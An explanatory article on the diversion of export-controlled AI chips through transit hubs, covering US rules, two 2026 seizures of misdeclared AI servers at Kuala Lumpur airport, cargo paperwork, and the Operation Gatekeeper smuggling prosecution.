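# Customs seizures of AI servers declared as computer components: how chip diversion is detected at transit hubs

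## AI servers, export controls and transit hubs

AI chip diversion means sending export-controlled AI chips to a buyer or country other than the one the authorities approved or the exporter declared. An AI chip is a processor made for training or running AI models, such as the H100 and the newer B300 from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but some reach China anyway. One route is through the airports and ports of third countries, inside servers declared to customs as ordinary components. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport announced two such finds in 2026, one from June and one from October.

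Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also maintained that the company had complied with the export rules. The scale of the smuggling and guilt in any particular case are much harder to establish than its existence. Most of what the public knows about individual shipments comes from customs statements and prosecutors' allegations that no court has yet tested.

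### What an AI server is

An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips, usually eight, and sold as one unit for data centres. The chip, packaged with its memory, fits in the palm of a hand and cannot work on its own. A manufacturer can mount it on an accelerator card, which slides into a slot in an ordinary computer. For heavier work, the manufacturer puts eight chips on a baseboard, a large circuit board that connects them with fast links. An AI server combines this baseboard with a chassis, ordinary processors, storage, network ports, power supplies and many fans.

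*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a US Commerce Department agent in a Texas smuggling case, distinguishes AI servers from ordinary servers by their chips. Both have central processing units, which run the operating system and applications, but AI servers also have graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The complaint lists single H100 and H200 chips, baseboards, and complete servers from the manufacturer Supermicro, all of which needed a US licence to go to China during the alleged scheme. Removing these parts from a server therefore does not exempt them from export controls, but a customs officer who opens the box will see components instead of a complete server.

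AI servers are heavy and very expensive. The DGX H100, Nvidia's own-brand eight-chip server, weighs about 130 kilograms unpacked. An accelerator card weighs a kilogram or two, and an ordinary rack server perhaps 20 or 30. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports a value of about $13 million, including duties and taxes, for the 72 servers seized in June, or roughly $180,000 each. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) reports a value of $12.2 million for the 30 servers seized in October, or about $400,000 each. The difference could be due to the chip models, the number of chips per machine, or how the goods were valued.

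If the seized servers weighed about as much as a DGX H100, they were worth between $1,400 and $3,100 a kilogram. Air freight normally costs a few dollars a kilogram, so a detour through two extra airports adds almost nothing to their price. Thirty servers weigh about four tonnes and take up only a small part of one cargo aircraft.

The high price reflects scarcity as well as performance. Only a few companies can make chips this complex, and the special memory the chips need is in short supply, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. Buyers barred by the rules pay an additional premium, which is the smuggler's margin.

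### US controls from October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, began restricting shipments to China of the most powerful AI chips and of computers containing them. Fox quotes the official purpose, which was to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, in which BIS included nuclear weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance. A chip that can train a shopping assistant can also run a weapons simulation, and no seller can supply it for the first use alone, so the rules depend on where a chip goes and who will use it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider aim behind the later rules, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI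 models, including civilian ones.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by developing chips specifically for the Chinese market. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended controls to more of Nvidia's chips, including the ones made for China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which would have set up a tiered licensing system for the entire world. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

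Policy towards China itself then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now decides case by case, under demanding conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

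As of December 2026, a seller may apply for a licence to ship Nvidia's H200, AMD's comparable MI325X, and weaker chips such as the H100 from the United States to users in China. Nvidia's stronger Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, still cannot be exported directly to China, as Quaggin (2026) noted in July in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

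The easing covers only exports from the United States, not re-exports from transit hubs. If somebody buys an H200 server for use in Malaysia and then wants to send it on to China, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to Chinese companies' operations outside China, such as a Chinese firm's data centre in a third country.

Licensed sales to China have been intermittent. According to Quaggin, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial", although about ten Chinese firms had approval to buy. Sales then picked up. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer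 shipping them but gave no reason.

Beijing has also been holding back the trade because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to only $4,000 a chip. Even the cheaper of the Kuala Lumpur servers work out at over $20,000 a chip if each held eight. The stockpile may include chips sold in other periods or through other channels, or the estimate may be too high.

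While the H200 rules were loosening, the United States tightened the rules for transit countries. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals mainly with data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop buyers from getting around the physical controls by renting. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds a less-noticed licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS justified by citing the risk of diversion. Deals with qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt, and some shipments already on their way had 30 days' grace. The rule also formally scrapped most of the January 2025 scheme.

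On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would further restrict China's access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

### One crate from factory to onward flight

An invented example shows who handles an AI server on its way through a hub, and what each of them knows about it.

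A manufacturer might assemble an eight-chip server in Taiwan and sell it to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a Malaysian company that says it is fitting out a data centre. The Malaysian company is the declared end user, meaning the organisation named as the final user of the goods. The manufacturer and Nvidia may never have met it.

The distributor hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport and paperwork for the owner of the goods. Forwarders work largely from what their customers tell them. In the Texas case, a representative of an American logistics company told agents that orders from one Chinese client typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. Warehouse staff who have only that information can move a few million dollars' worth of AI chips without knowing it. The US government also relies on information from exporters and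 their forwarders. The exporter, or a forwarder acting for it, must file an electronic declaration for any export worth $2,500 or more, and knowingly filing a false one is a crime.

The airline accepts the crate under an air waybill, which is both a receipt and a transport contract, and flies it to Kuala Lumpur. Ground staff move it into a warehouse in the airport's free zone, an area inside the country where traders can hold goods and move them on without formally importing them or paying tax (Malaysian sources also write "free trade zone" or "free commercial zone"). The zone operator records what comes in and what goes out. Customs officers can open crates there, but they open very few.

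What happens next determines which word applies:

- **Transit** means that the crate is only passing through Malaysia on its way to another country.
- **Transshipment** is transit with a change of aircraft, ship or vehicle along the way.
- **Re-export** means that somebody in Malaysia sends on to another country goods that came from abroad.

All three are lawful and routine. US export law also applies to the chip on these later legs, so a shipment from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong can need a US licence even if it has never entered the United States.

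In this example the Malaysian company has no data centre. It hires a second forwarder, describes the contents as computer parts, and books the crate onto a flight to Hong Kong for a buyer whom nobody mentioned to the manufacturer. The company has diverted the crate, which differs from a lawful shipment only in its missing licence and false papers. Cargo handlers could move both through the same warehouse and onto the same aircraft without noticing a difference. Fox alleges a similar real case, in which a Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs and shipping records show them ending up in China, partly by way of Singapore and Malaysia.

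### Why diverters use hubs

Malaysia's customs department believes a syndicate chose Malaysia as a transit point so that no restrictions would apply when the servers left for their next destination, the Associated Press reported in October. This route makes sense for the seller because a Blackwell server going straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen needs a US licence that BIS will almost certainly refuse. Until 19 November 2026, the same server could generally go to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, as long as the seller had no reason to suspect it would be diverted. Malaysia has required its own permit for onward shipments since 2025, but customs officers can enforce this only when shippers declare the goods honestly or when they decide to open a shipment themselves.

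The volume of lawful trade also helps to hide diversion. Malaysia assembles and tests a good share of the world's chips and is building data centres quickly, so a local company ordering AI servers looks normal. Singapore is a regional base for electronics distributors. Hong Kong has one of the world's busiest cargo airports and sits next to Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics trade. All three handle a great many pallets labelled as computer parts, and nearly all of them are labelled correctly.

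Cargo also moves through free zones quickly and with few formalities. Goods in the zone are exempt from import duty, so customs has little financial reason to check their value or description, and a hub that holds up cargo loses business to its neighbours. According to The Next Web, a free zone can also be used to hide a shipment's origin. The papers for the second flight can show a Malaysian sender and a Malaysian airport, and an officer at the destination may never learn that the crate started in Taiwan.

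Unlike the other two hubs, Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export controls, so sending a controlled server there without a licence breaks US rules even if it goes no further. That makes Hong Kong more useful to smugglers as the last stop before the mainland than as a cover address. The reported H200 stockpile complicates cargo inspection there, because large numbers of licensed Nvidia chips may be waiting in the same city that smuggled ones pass through.

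Using a hub is also risky for the smuggler, because the crate has to wait for a second flight, sometimes for days, in a warehouse that customs officers can enter. Once that flight leaves, the officers no longer have access to the crate.

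## The June and October 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

At least twice in 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized AI servers in the free zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport (KLIA) while the servers were waiting to be flown to another Asian country. The papers for both consignments described them as components. Almost everything publicly known about the seizures comes from two customs press conferences, so it is the investigators' account, given while the investigations were still open.

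### The 72 servers found in June

At about 4.30pm on 5 June, customs officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in the airport's free commercial zone, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil*. Zulkifli Muhammad, the airport's customs director, announced the find on 26 June at a press conference in the cargo complex, where officers showed photographers a pallet of the servers.

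Zulkifli said the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, and that a syndicate had declared them as "computer components" to avoid detection. Shipping them onward required a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, and customs said the shippers had none. The department valued the servers at RM52.92 million (about $12.9 million), including duties and taxes.

The papers also listed Malaysia as a transit destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If so, the shippers hid what the goods were but disclosed that they would leave Malaysia. That lie is easier to keep up than a false claim that the servers were for a Malaysian data centre, because it needs no Malaysian end user.

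The reports differ on whom customs was questioning. The Star reported that officers had detained one person to assist the investigation, and its follow-up the next day, *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA*, called that person a suspect. A Reuters story in The Straits Times did not mention a detention but said customs had called in a Malaysian company that facilitated the shipment. BusinessToday's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* described it as a local logistics company. These accounts are compatible, and the detained person may or may not have worked for the company. Neither a detention nor a summons is a charge, and a logistics company can ship AI servers in good faith.

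Zulkifli announced a second find at the same press conference. On 10 June, officers in the free zone had opened six boxes wrapped in black plastic and found 4,760 vape cartridges hidden in computer casings. They believed the liquid contained methamphetamine. Officers found these cartridges and the AI servers disguised as computer parts within five days. The drug find gives them a reason unrelated to export controls to open boxes of computer parts.

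In 2025 Malaysia investigated reports that a Chinese company was using servers with Nvidia chips in the country to develop AI, but found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The June 2026 seizure gave the authorities physical evidence of a suspected offence, although those servers were passing through Malaysia, not being used there.

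### The 30 servers found in October

Officers found the second shipment at about 11.30am on 15 October while inspecting a warehouse in the same free zone. The 30 servers had arrived under a single air waybill, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the Malaysian news agency Bernama. Customs announced the seizure on 28 October, this time through Aspalila Ag Tuah, by then the airport's customs director.

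Her account closely resembled the one from June. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another without the required permit. The documents described them as "electronic components" according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), and as "electric components" according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The difference probably comes from translation. Customs valued the servers at about RM49.5 million, nearly as much as in June, although there were fewer than half as many.

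Customs had again called in a Malaysian firm that facilitated the shipment, but did not say whether it was the firm from the June case. The newsletter Popular AI, citing the newspaper Malay Mail, reports that officers had made no arrests over the October shipment by the time of the briefing. On 31 October, the newsletter noted that no court had ruled on the allegation that the shippers chose the cargo description to avoid detection.

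Aspalila said customs suspected that the network behind the June shipment had also organised this one, but she did not say what linked the two. The shared method is weak evidence by itself, since any smuggler might declare a server as a component and send it through a free zone. A forwarder, consignee or bank account common to both shipments would be much stronger evidence, and investigators may have found one while looking into the June shipment.

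If customs is right, the network lost 72 servers at KLIA and less than five months later sent 30 costlier ones through the same airport under almost the same description. That would be odd for a careful smuggler. The network may have earned enough on other shipments to absorb the loss, or it may have had machines already on order and no other route ready. Different people may instead have been responsible for the two shipments.

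### What customs has not disclosed

At the two press conferences, customs did not name:

- the chip model or its manufacturer
- the country that the servers came from, or the one they were going to
- the seller, the buyer or the Malaysian firms
- anybody in the alleged syndicate.

It also did not explain why officers had inspected these particular consignments.

Customs must already know some of this. An air waybill gives the airports of departure and destination and names a sender and a recipient, although these may be front companies. Officers who can tell that a server contains advanced AI chips have probably also read the model number. Both directors declined to give more details, citing the continuing investigation. Publishing them could alert a buyer that investigators had traced a particular shipment.

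Of the undisclosed details, the chip model matters most for checking the allegation. Malaysia's permit rule covers high-performance AI chips of US origin that meet certain technical thresholds. Customs said the servers needed a permit, which implies that they contained such chips, and Nvidia is the most likely maker because it dominates that market. But BusinessToday reports that Zulkifli declined even to say where the chips came from. Popular AI notes that without a model number, nobody outside the investigation can check which threshold the servers met.

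China is the natural guess for the destination. Shippers have reason to take a detour around restrictions only if a direct shipment would face them, and in Asia the restrictions on AI chips weigh most heavily on China, including Hong Kong. However, the next stop may have been another hub, since goods can be transshipped more than once.

The reports also do not make clear whether officers knew what they were looking for. BusinessToday writes that a team "raided" the free zone in June, which suggests a tip-off, while The Straits Times writes that authorities were "carrying out an inspection", which suggests routine work. Both may be the reporters' own wording. A tip-off or a lead from the earlier case seems more likely in October because of the suspected link to the June network, but customs has not confirmed either.

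### What the values suggest about the hardware

The servers seized in October were worth, on average, more than twice as much as those seized in June. The exchange rate hardly changed between the two announcements, so it cannot explain the difference.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Customs value | RM52.92 million, including duties and taxes | about RM49.5 million |
| Value per server | RM735,000 (about $180,000) | RM1.65 million (about $400,000) |
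| Value per chip, at eight chips a server | about $22,000 | about $50,000 |
| Value per chip, at four chips a server | about $45,000 | about $101,000 |

Customs may have calculated the totals from a fixed value per server. RM52.92 million divided by 72 is exactly RM735,000, and RM49.5 million divided by 30 is exactly RM1.65 million. Other seizures at the airport fit the same pattern. Customs valued the 4,760 vape cartridges at RM1.19 million, which is RM250 each. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes illicit ciggies, drugs and e-bikes in multiple cases* (2025) reports that in August 2025 officers in the same free zone found 464,000 contraband cigarettes declared as "courier bags". Customs valued those at RM357,280, which is exactly RM0.77 each.

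The department appears to pick a price for one item and multiply it by the number of items. If it did so here, officers treated all 72 servers in June as the same product, and likewise all 30 in October. That would fit a bulk order for a data centre better than a mixed lot collected from resellers.

This still does not show where the price came from. It could be the invoice price, the manufacturer's price, an estimate of what the server would sell for in China, or an outside expert's figure. Customs can hardly have relied on an invoice for drugs, so it evidently estimates the value of some goods. An invoice would be poor evidence for the servers too, because whoever lied about the contents may also have lied about the value.

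Taxes explain little of the gap. Customs also included unpaid duties and taxes in its value for the cigarettes, where they make up a large part of the total. But Malaysia generally charges no import duty on computers, and its usual sales tax rates are 5% and 10%. Removing a 10% tax from the June figure would leave about RM668,000 a server and widen the gap if the October figure excludes tax. If the October figure also includes tax, the ratio between the two stays the same.

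Differences in hardware are a better explanation. New eight-chip H100 servers sold for very roughly $250,000 to $350,000 in 2024 and 2025, and eight-chip servers from the newer Blackwell generation sold for about $400,000 and up. At those prices, the October machines could be Blackwell servers at the cheap end or well-equipped servers of the previous generation. The June machines look too cheap to be new servers with eight H100s. They might have had eight older or weaker chips, or been second-hand.

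The June servers might also have had only four chips each. Each chip would then be worth about $45,000, close to the $50,000 per chip for the October servers if those held eight each. In that case, both consignments could have contained the same chip model.

A more speculative possibility is that the June "servers" were parts of a larger system. Nvidia sells a rack-sized system of 72 Blackwell chips, with four chips in each of 18 slim computers called compute trays. Seventy-two trays would fill exactly four racks, and at press estimates of around $3 million a rack, their total value would be near the June figure. The match could be a coincidence, since 72 is divisible by many numbers, and racks of this kind are awkward to smuggle and install because they need liquid cooling and special switches. Still, it shows that many different products could fit the same figure.

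Customs has not published a chip count for either consignment. Together they held 102 servers, which would contain 816 chips at eight per server or 408 at four.

### The claim of five cases

In October, according to AsiaOne, Aspalila tied the syndicate to at least five cases and put the total value of the chips seized in them at more than RM100 million. The Associated Press story in Fortune reports five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. Popular AI describes the October find as the fifth case in 2026 linked to the suspected network.

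The June and October seizures together come to RM102.42 million. If the total for all five cases is only just over RM100 million, the other three account for almost none of it.

The other three cases may have involved few goods or none. Officers could have learned from shipping records about consignments that had already left, or the network could have abandoned an attempt. The Associated Press wording is consistent with this but does not prove it, because an attempt to smuggle servers may or may not end in a seizure. A "case" may also be an investigation file rather than a shipment, and one consignment could produce several files if several companies handled it.

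The other cases may instead have involved substantial seizures, with "more than RM100 million" as a loose minimum. AsiaOne's wording fits this reading better because it connects the seizures to the cases as a group. But if each of the other three cases had involved just ten servers, at the lower June price, they would have added RM22 million and brought the total to about RM124 million. An official would have had little reason to round that down to "more than RM100 million".

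The Associated Press sentence could also mean that the October shipment is in addition to the five cases. The June seizure would then account for RM52.92 million, and the four unknown cases would together account for at least RM47 million. This conflicts with Popular AI's description of October as the fifth case and with the simplest reading of AsiaOne's report.

The kind of goods seized is also uncertain. AsiaOne refers to seizures of chips, while Popular AI refers only to goods worth more than RM100 million. If Popular AI's wording is closer to what Aspalila said, some of the smaller cases may not have involved AI servers.

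The five-case total of "more than RM100 million" is probably the June and October seizures added together, perhaps with a little more from the other cases. The two seizures come to RM102.42 million, which an official would round to that figure. Adding the five-case total to them would therefore probably count both seizures twice.

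## How false paperwork hides an AI server

Malaysian customs has released only two words from the paperwork for each Kuala Lumpur shipment, "computer components" in June and "electronic components" in October. But air cargo travels with a fairly standard set of documents, and US prosecutors have described the false papers in one smuggling case in detail. Together, these give a good idea of how a false description can get a server most of the way through an airport.

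### The cargo documents and what customs sees of them

The seller of a server writes a commercial invoice, which lists the goods, the price and the buyer. A packing list adds the number, weight and contents of the boxes. The freight forwarder then gives its customer a house waybill, which names the customer and the recipient.

Forwarders usually put several customers' goods on a flight as one load. The airline issues a master waybill for that load, with the forwarder as sender and the forwarder's agent abroad as recipient. The waybill's only description of the goods may be "consolidation". The airline lists the waybills for each flight in a manifest. Shipping lines do much the same, using bills of lading instead of waybills.

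Practice differs between countries, but for goods in transit it is roughly this:

| Document | Who prepares it | When customs at the hub sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | Seller | Usually only if officers ask |
| Packing list | Seller or warehouse | Usually only if officers ask |
| House waybill | Freight forwarder | With the manifest in some countries, on request in others |
| Master waybill | Airline or forwarder | With the manifest |
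| Manifest | Airline or shipping line | Before or on arrival |
| Free zone or transit declaration | Local forwarder or agent | When the goods move, if the country requires one |
| Export declaration | Exporter or forwarder | Normally never, because it goes to customs in the country of departure |

An officer at a hub therefore knows most shipments as one line in a manifest, with a few words of description, a number of pieces, a weight, and two names that may both belong to forwarders. Some hubs require little more. Singapore normally requires no permit for uncontrolled goods that change aircraft inside one free zone on a through waybill (one that covers the whole journey). Hong Kong exempts such cargo from its ordinary import and export declarations. These exemptions spare honest traders a lot of pointless paperwork, but Singapore's depends on the goods being uncontrolled, and smugglers lie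 about whether they are.

Re-export can hide the first seller because the goods leave the hub under a new waybill. An officer who has both waybills can compare them, and the obvious company to ask for them is a local forwarder that handled both flights. That may be why Malaysian customs called in a local firm after each seizure.

The more informative papers may be far from the cargo. In the Texas case, agents searched a New Jersey warehouse that was expecting 40 pallets of AI hardware. According to Fox, they found one invoice, as well as two bills of lading in discarded packaging.

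### Why "computer components" is nearly true

Traders in almost every country declare goods to customs under a tariff code from the Harmonized System, a list that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first four digits of a code are its heading. In the 2022 edition, which was in force in 2026, three headings matter here:

- 8471 covers complete computers, including AI servers.
- 8473 covers computer parts and accessories. Accelerator cards and baseboards usually belong here.
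- 8542 covers integrated circuits, meaning the chips themselves.

A shipper who declares an AI server as computer components has in effect moved it from tariff heading 8471, which covers computers, to 8473, which covers their parts. The description is false but close to the truth, because a server is made of computer components, and a company building a data centre might well call each server a component. An officer who opens the box expecting components will see circuit boards, fans and power supplies.

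Under the Harmonized System, a computer that arrives incomplete or unassembled still counts as a computer if it has the essential character of one, so a server missing a disk is still classified as a computer. Importers and customs services disagree in good faith about where that line falls. A shipper who declares the wrong heading can therefore claim an honest mistake, at least until officers ask for the export permit.

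The officer could not have identified the goods as controlled even from a correct tariff code. Heading 8471 covers office laptops as well as AI servers. Export control lists use their own numbers, which depend on performance. Fox gives the main US threshold for chips as a "total processing performance" of 4,800, which is a chip's operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The tariff code does not include that score, so an officer has to get the model number from somewhere else.

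Customs has not disclosed which tariff code the Kuala Lumpur shippers used, or whether they had to give one at all.

### Why the tariff gives customs little reason to look

A wrong tariff heading normally matters to customs because the government loses revenue. But under the Information Technology Agreement, which a group of World Trade Organization members concluded in December 1996, participants charge no ordinary import duty on a list of products that includes computers, computer parts and integrated circuits. Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan, China and the United States all take part, so they charge no ordinary duty on an AI server, even outside a free zone, whether the shipper declares it as a computer, a part or a chip.

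Sales tax would have been due only if the servers had entered the Malaysian market. At 10%, it would have been RM165,000 on one of the October machines.

The load of contraband cigarettes from the same zone in 2025 was worth about a fifth as much as one of the October servers, but much of that value was unpaid tax. An officer who corrects the description of a server in transit collects nothing. A customs service that ranked shipments by the tax at risk would therefore put these servers near the bottom, although customs services also enforce prohibitions, and Malaysian officers evidently do open boxes of computer parts.

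### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation that prosecutors announced on 8 December 2025, is the best-documented case of misdescribed AI chips. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

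Prosecutors also brought conspiracy charges against Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT firm. The Wire China, a business magazine, reported in early 2026 that both had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston. The account of their part in the scheme comes from prosecutors.

The table combines Fox's complaint with details of the court documents on Hsu reported in The Wire China and in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

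| When | Goods | Description | Stated user or destination | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 60 H100 baseboards, $10.8 million | "Computer Servers" | A US end user | Went to Hong Kong through Singapore |
| February 2025 | 32 baseboards, part of a $55.6 million order | Misclassified, exact words unpublished | An AI company in Thailand | Agents detained them in Atlanta |
| March to May 2025 | Several shipments, quantities mostly unpublished | "Adapter group", "adapter module", "adapter board" | A freight facility near Toronto airport | Probably went on to China |
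| May 2025 | Baseboards, servers and H200 units, $30.3 million | "Adapter Group" | Australia, on the one invoice found | Agents detained them in New Jersey |
| June 2025 | 85 A100 chips, $663,000 | "Contactors Controller" and "PCIE Modules" | Germany, then Taiwan | Agents detained them before a flight |

The $160 million is the value of the chips Hsu ordered, and much less reached China. The Wire China, citing the plea agreement, reports that he ordered over 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, or about $23,000 a chip. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu paid $53 million, a third of the total, and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China, which would be roughly 2,200 chips at that price. Lenovo told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and the magazine found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took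 part in the scheme.

The Justice Department's figure for seizures, more than $50 million, includes cash. The three detained consignments in the table come to about $37 million, assuming the Atlanta baseboards cost the average price for their order. Another $1 million is cash the alleged smugglers paid to get the New Jersey goods back from an undercover agent they mistook for a thief. These accounts do not itemise the remaining $12 million or more. Not all the seized goods were Hsu's, since a retailer in Massachusetts had supplied part of the New Jersey hardware.

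The "adapter" shipments are the best evidence that false descriptions can work. A New York shipping company filed export declarations with that description from 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, and Fox mentions no official who questioned them at the time. The false descriptions were exposed in May, when agents looked up the filings after a tip about the pallets in New Jersey.

### Lies about what the goods are and what they are worth

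A shipper can lie about what the goods are, what they are worth, where they are going or who will use them. Each lie has to be consistent with the shipper's other lies and with records that other people keep.

The papers for the shipment of 85 chips contradicted each other. The commodity description was "Contactors Controller, Non-Hazardous". A contactor is a heavy-duty electrical switch, such as one used to start a motor. But the packing list, invoice and waybills for the same boxes had "PCIE Modules", which are computer parts. An officer could notice the mismatch without knowing anything about AI chips. When officials asked for more documents, according to Fox, an employee of a Shenzhen technology company supplied a "PCIE Module Catalogue", which supported the second description but made the first less credible.

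Workers also covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with stickers for a brand called "SANDKYAN", and agents who searched for it found no such company or product. In the complaint against Gong, Christopher O'Neill, another Commerce Department agent, reproduces messages from a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 8 May 2025 a member posted that the new labels described the product as an adapter module made in China. Five days later, agents in the warehouse saw "SANDKYAN" boxes labeled "Made in Taiwan". An unknown brand and conflicting countries of origin would together justify asking for the manufacturer's address, although the brand could belong to a small supplier and a real company may have factories in both places.

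According to Fox, Yuan allegedly let an employee remove the Nvidia labels from the 85 chips while they were in his company's office, but did not want substitute labels put on because they would look suspicious. Someone later added false labels anyway.

Because of the relabelling, agents could not determine the part number or model of 23 baseboards, even with the New Jersey goods in their possession. These may be A100s, since the alleged smugglers' inventory lists 43 "A100 GPU modules" and agents had identified 20 A100 baseboards, which leaves 23. If that is right, and if every baseboard and server held eight chips and every loose H200 unit was one chip, the warehouse contained about 1,460 AI chips.

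The export declarations for the adapters also had an empty field where the exporter can enter the US export control number, and a statement that the goods needed no licence. Fox treats the empty field as a concealment tactic. It is weak evidence on its own, because exporters of harmless goods may leave the field empty too. It is stronger evidence when the sender is a company without a real office.

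A false description can make goods sound more or less complex than they are. Hsu's first shipment contained baseboards, which are components, but he described them as computer servers. The Kuala Lumpur shippers allegedly declared servers as components. Either description can pass because ordinary servers and components both cross borders in huge numbers without a licence. "Components" may have become the safer word in Malaysia after the country introduced its permit rule in 2025, since an officer who reads "servers" might now ask about AI chips.

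None of the Gatekeeper filings alleges a false value, and Malaysian customs has not disclosed what value the Kuala Lumpur shippers declared. Because there is no duty to save, a smuggler's main reason to understate the price of an AI server is to make the description believable. The baseboards in Hsu's $55.6 million order cost about $185,000 each. Declaring an "adapter" at that price could raise questions, because adapters generally cost tens or hundreds of dollars, but a declared value of $200 would not match the bank records. The Wire China reports that a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025 and that Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount two days later.

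One of the March shipments consisted of 23 "Sandkyan Adapter Group" pieces, which agents believe were AI chips. If each piece was a baseboard at Hsu's price, its three pallets were worth about $4.3 million. Fox does not give the invoice value for comparison.

Comparing the declared value with the weight can also expose false paperwork. AI servers are worth $1,400 to $3,100 a kilogram, according to the estimate for the Kuala Lumpur seizures, while an ordinary rack server that weighs 25 kilograms and costs $10,000 is worth $400 a kilogram. But a shipper who declares the true weight and a modest value will produce a normal figure, so this check catches only shippers who declare the value honestly and lie about the rest.

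### Lies about where the goods are going and who will use them

The declarations for the adapters listed an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the ultimate destination. This was implausible because freight facilities forward goods and have no use for AI chips. Employees of the shipping company told agents that the person directing the shipments was in Hong Kong. For at least one shipment from the same company, the bill of lading named a Hong Kong logistics firm as the final recipient.

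The 85 chips changed destination within days. Agents first found them in a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said they handled only imports, with a packing slip for a company in Germany. An employee of the Shenzhen company had registered that German company at the German consulate in China, using a Chinese passport. After the agents' visit, a new forwarder took over and the papers listed a company in Taipei as the recipient. Sellers do sometimes find a new buyer after a cancellation, but seldom that quickly or just after a visit from export control officers.

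The only invoice in the other New Jersey warehouse recorded an Australian company's purchase of 100 H200 chips and listed Australia as the destination. The chips may have been meant for Australia when the seller wrote the invoice, but by May 2025 they were in a building where workers were covering up Nvidia labels.

Officers at a transit hub can check a shipment's declared destination against its onward flight booking. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that the paperwork in an AI server case listed false destinations.

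Lies about the end user are harder for customs to catch because the recipient listed on cargo documents may be only a forwarder. Sellers, banks and licensing officials hold most of the evidence. Hsu told Lenovo that his first order was for an American user, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He said the next order was for an AI company in Thailand, but the buyer was Fortune Global. Covering Katy News reports that Hao Global was inactive from its founding in 2014 until October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. A seller who visited or asked about the company's history would have had good reason to doubt a $160 million order.

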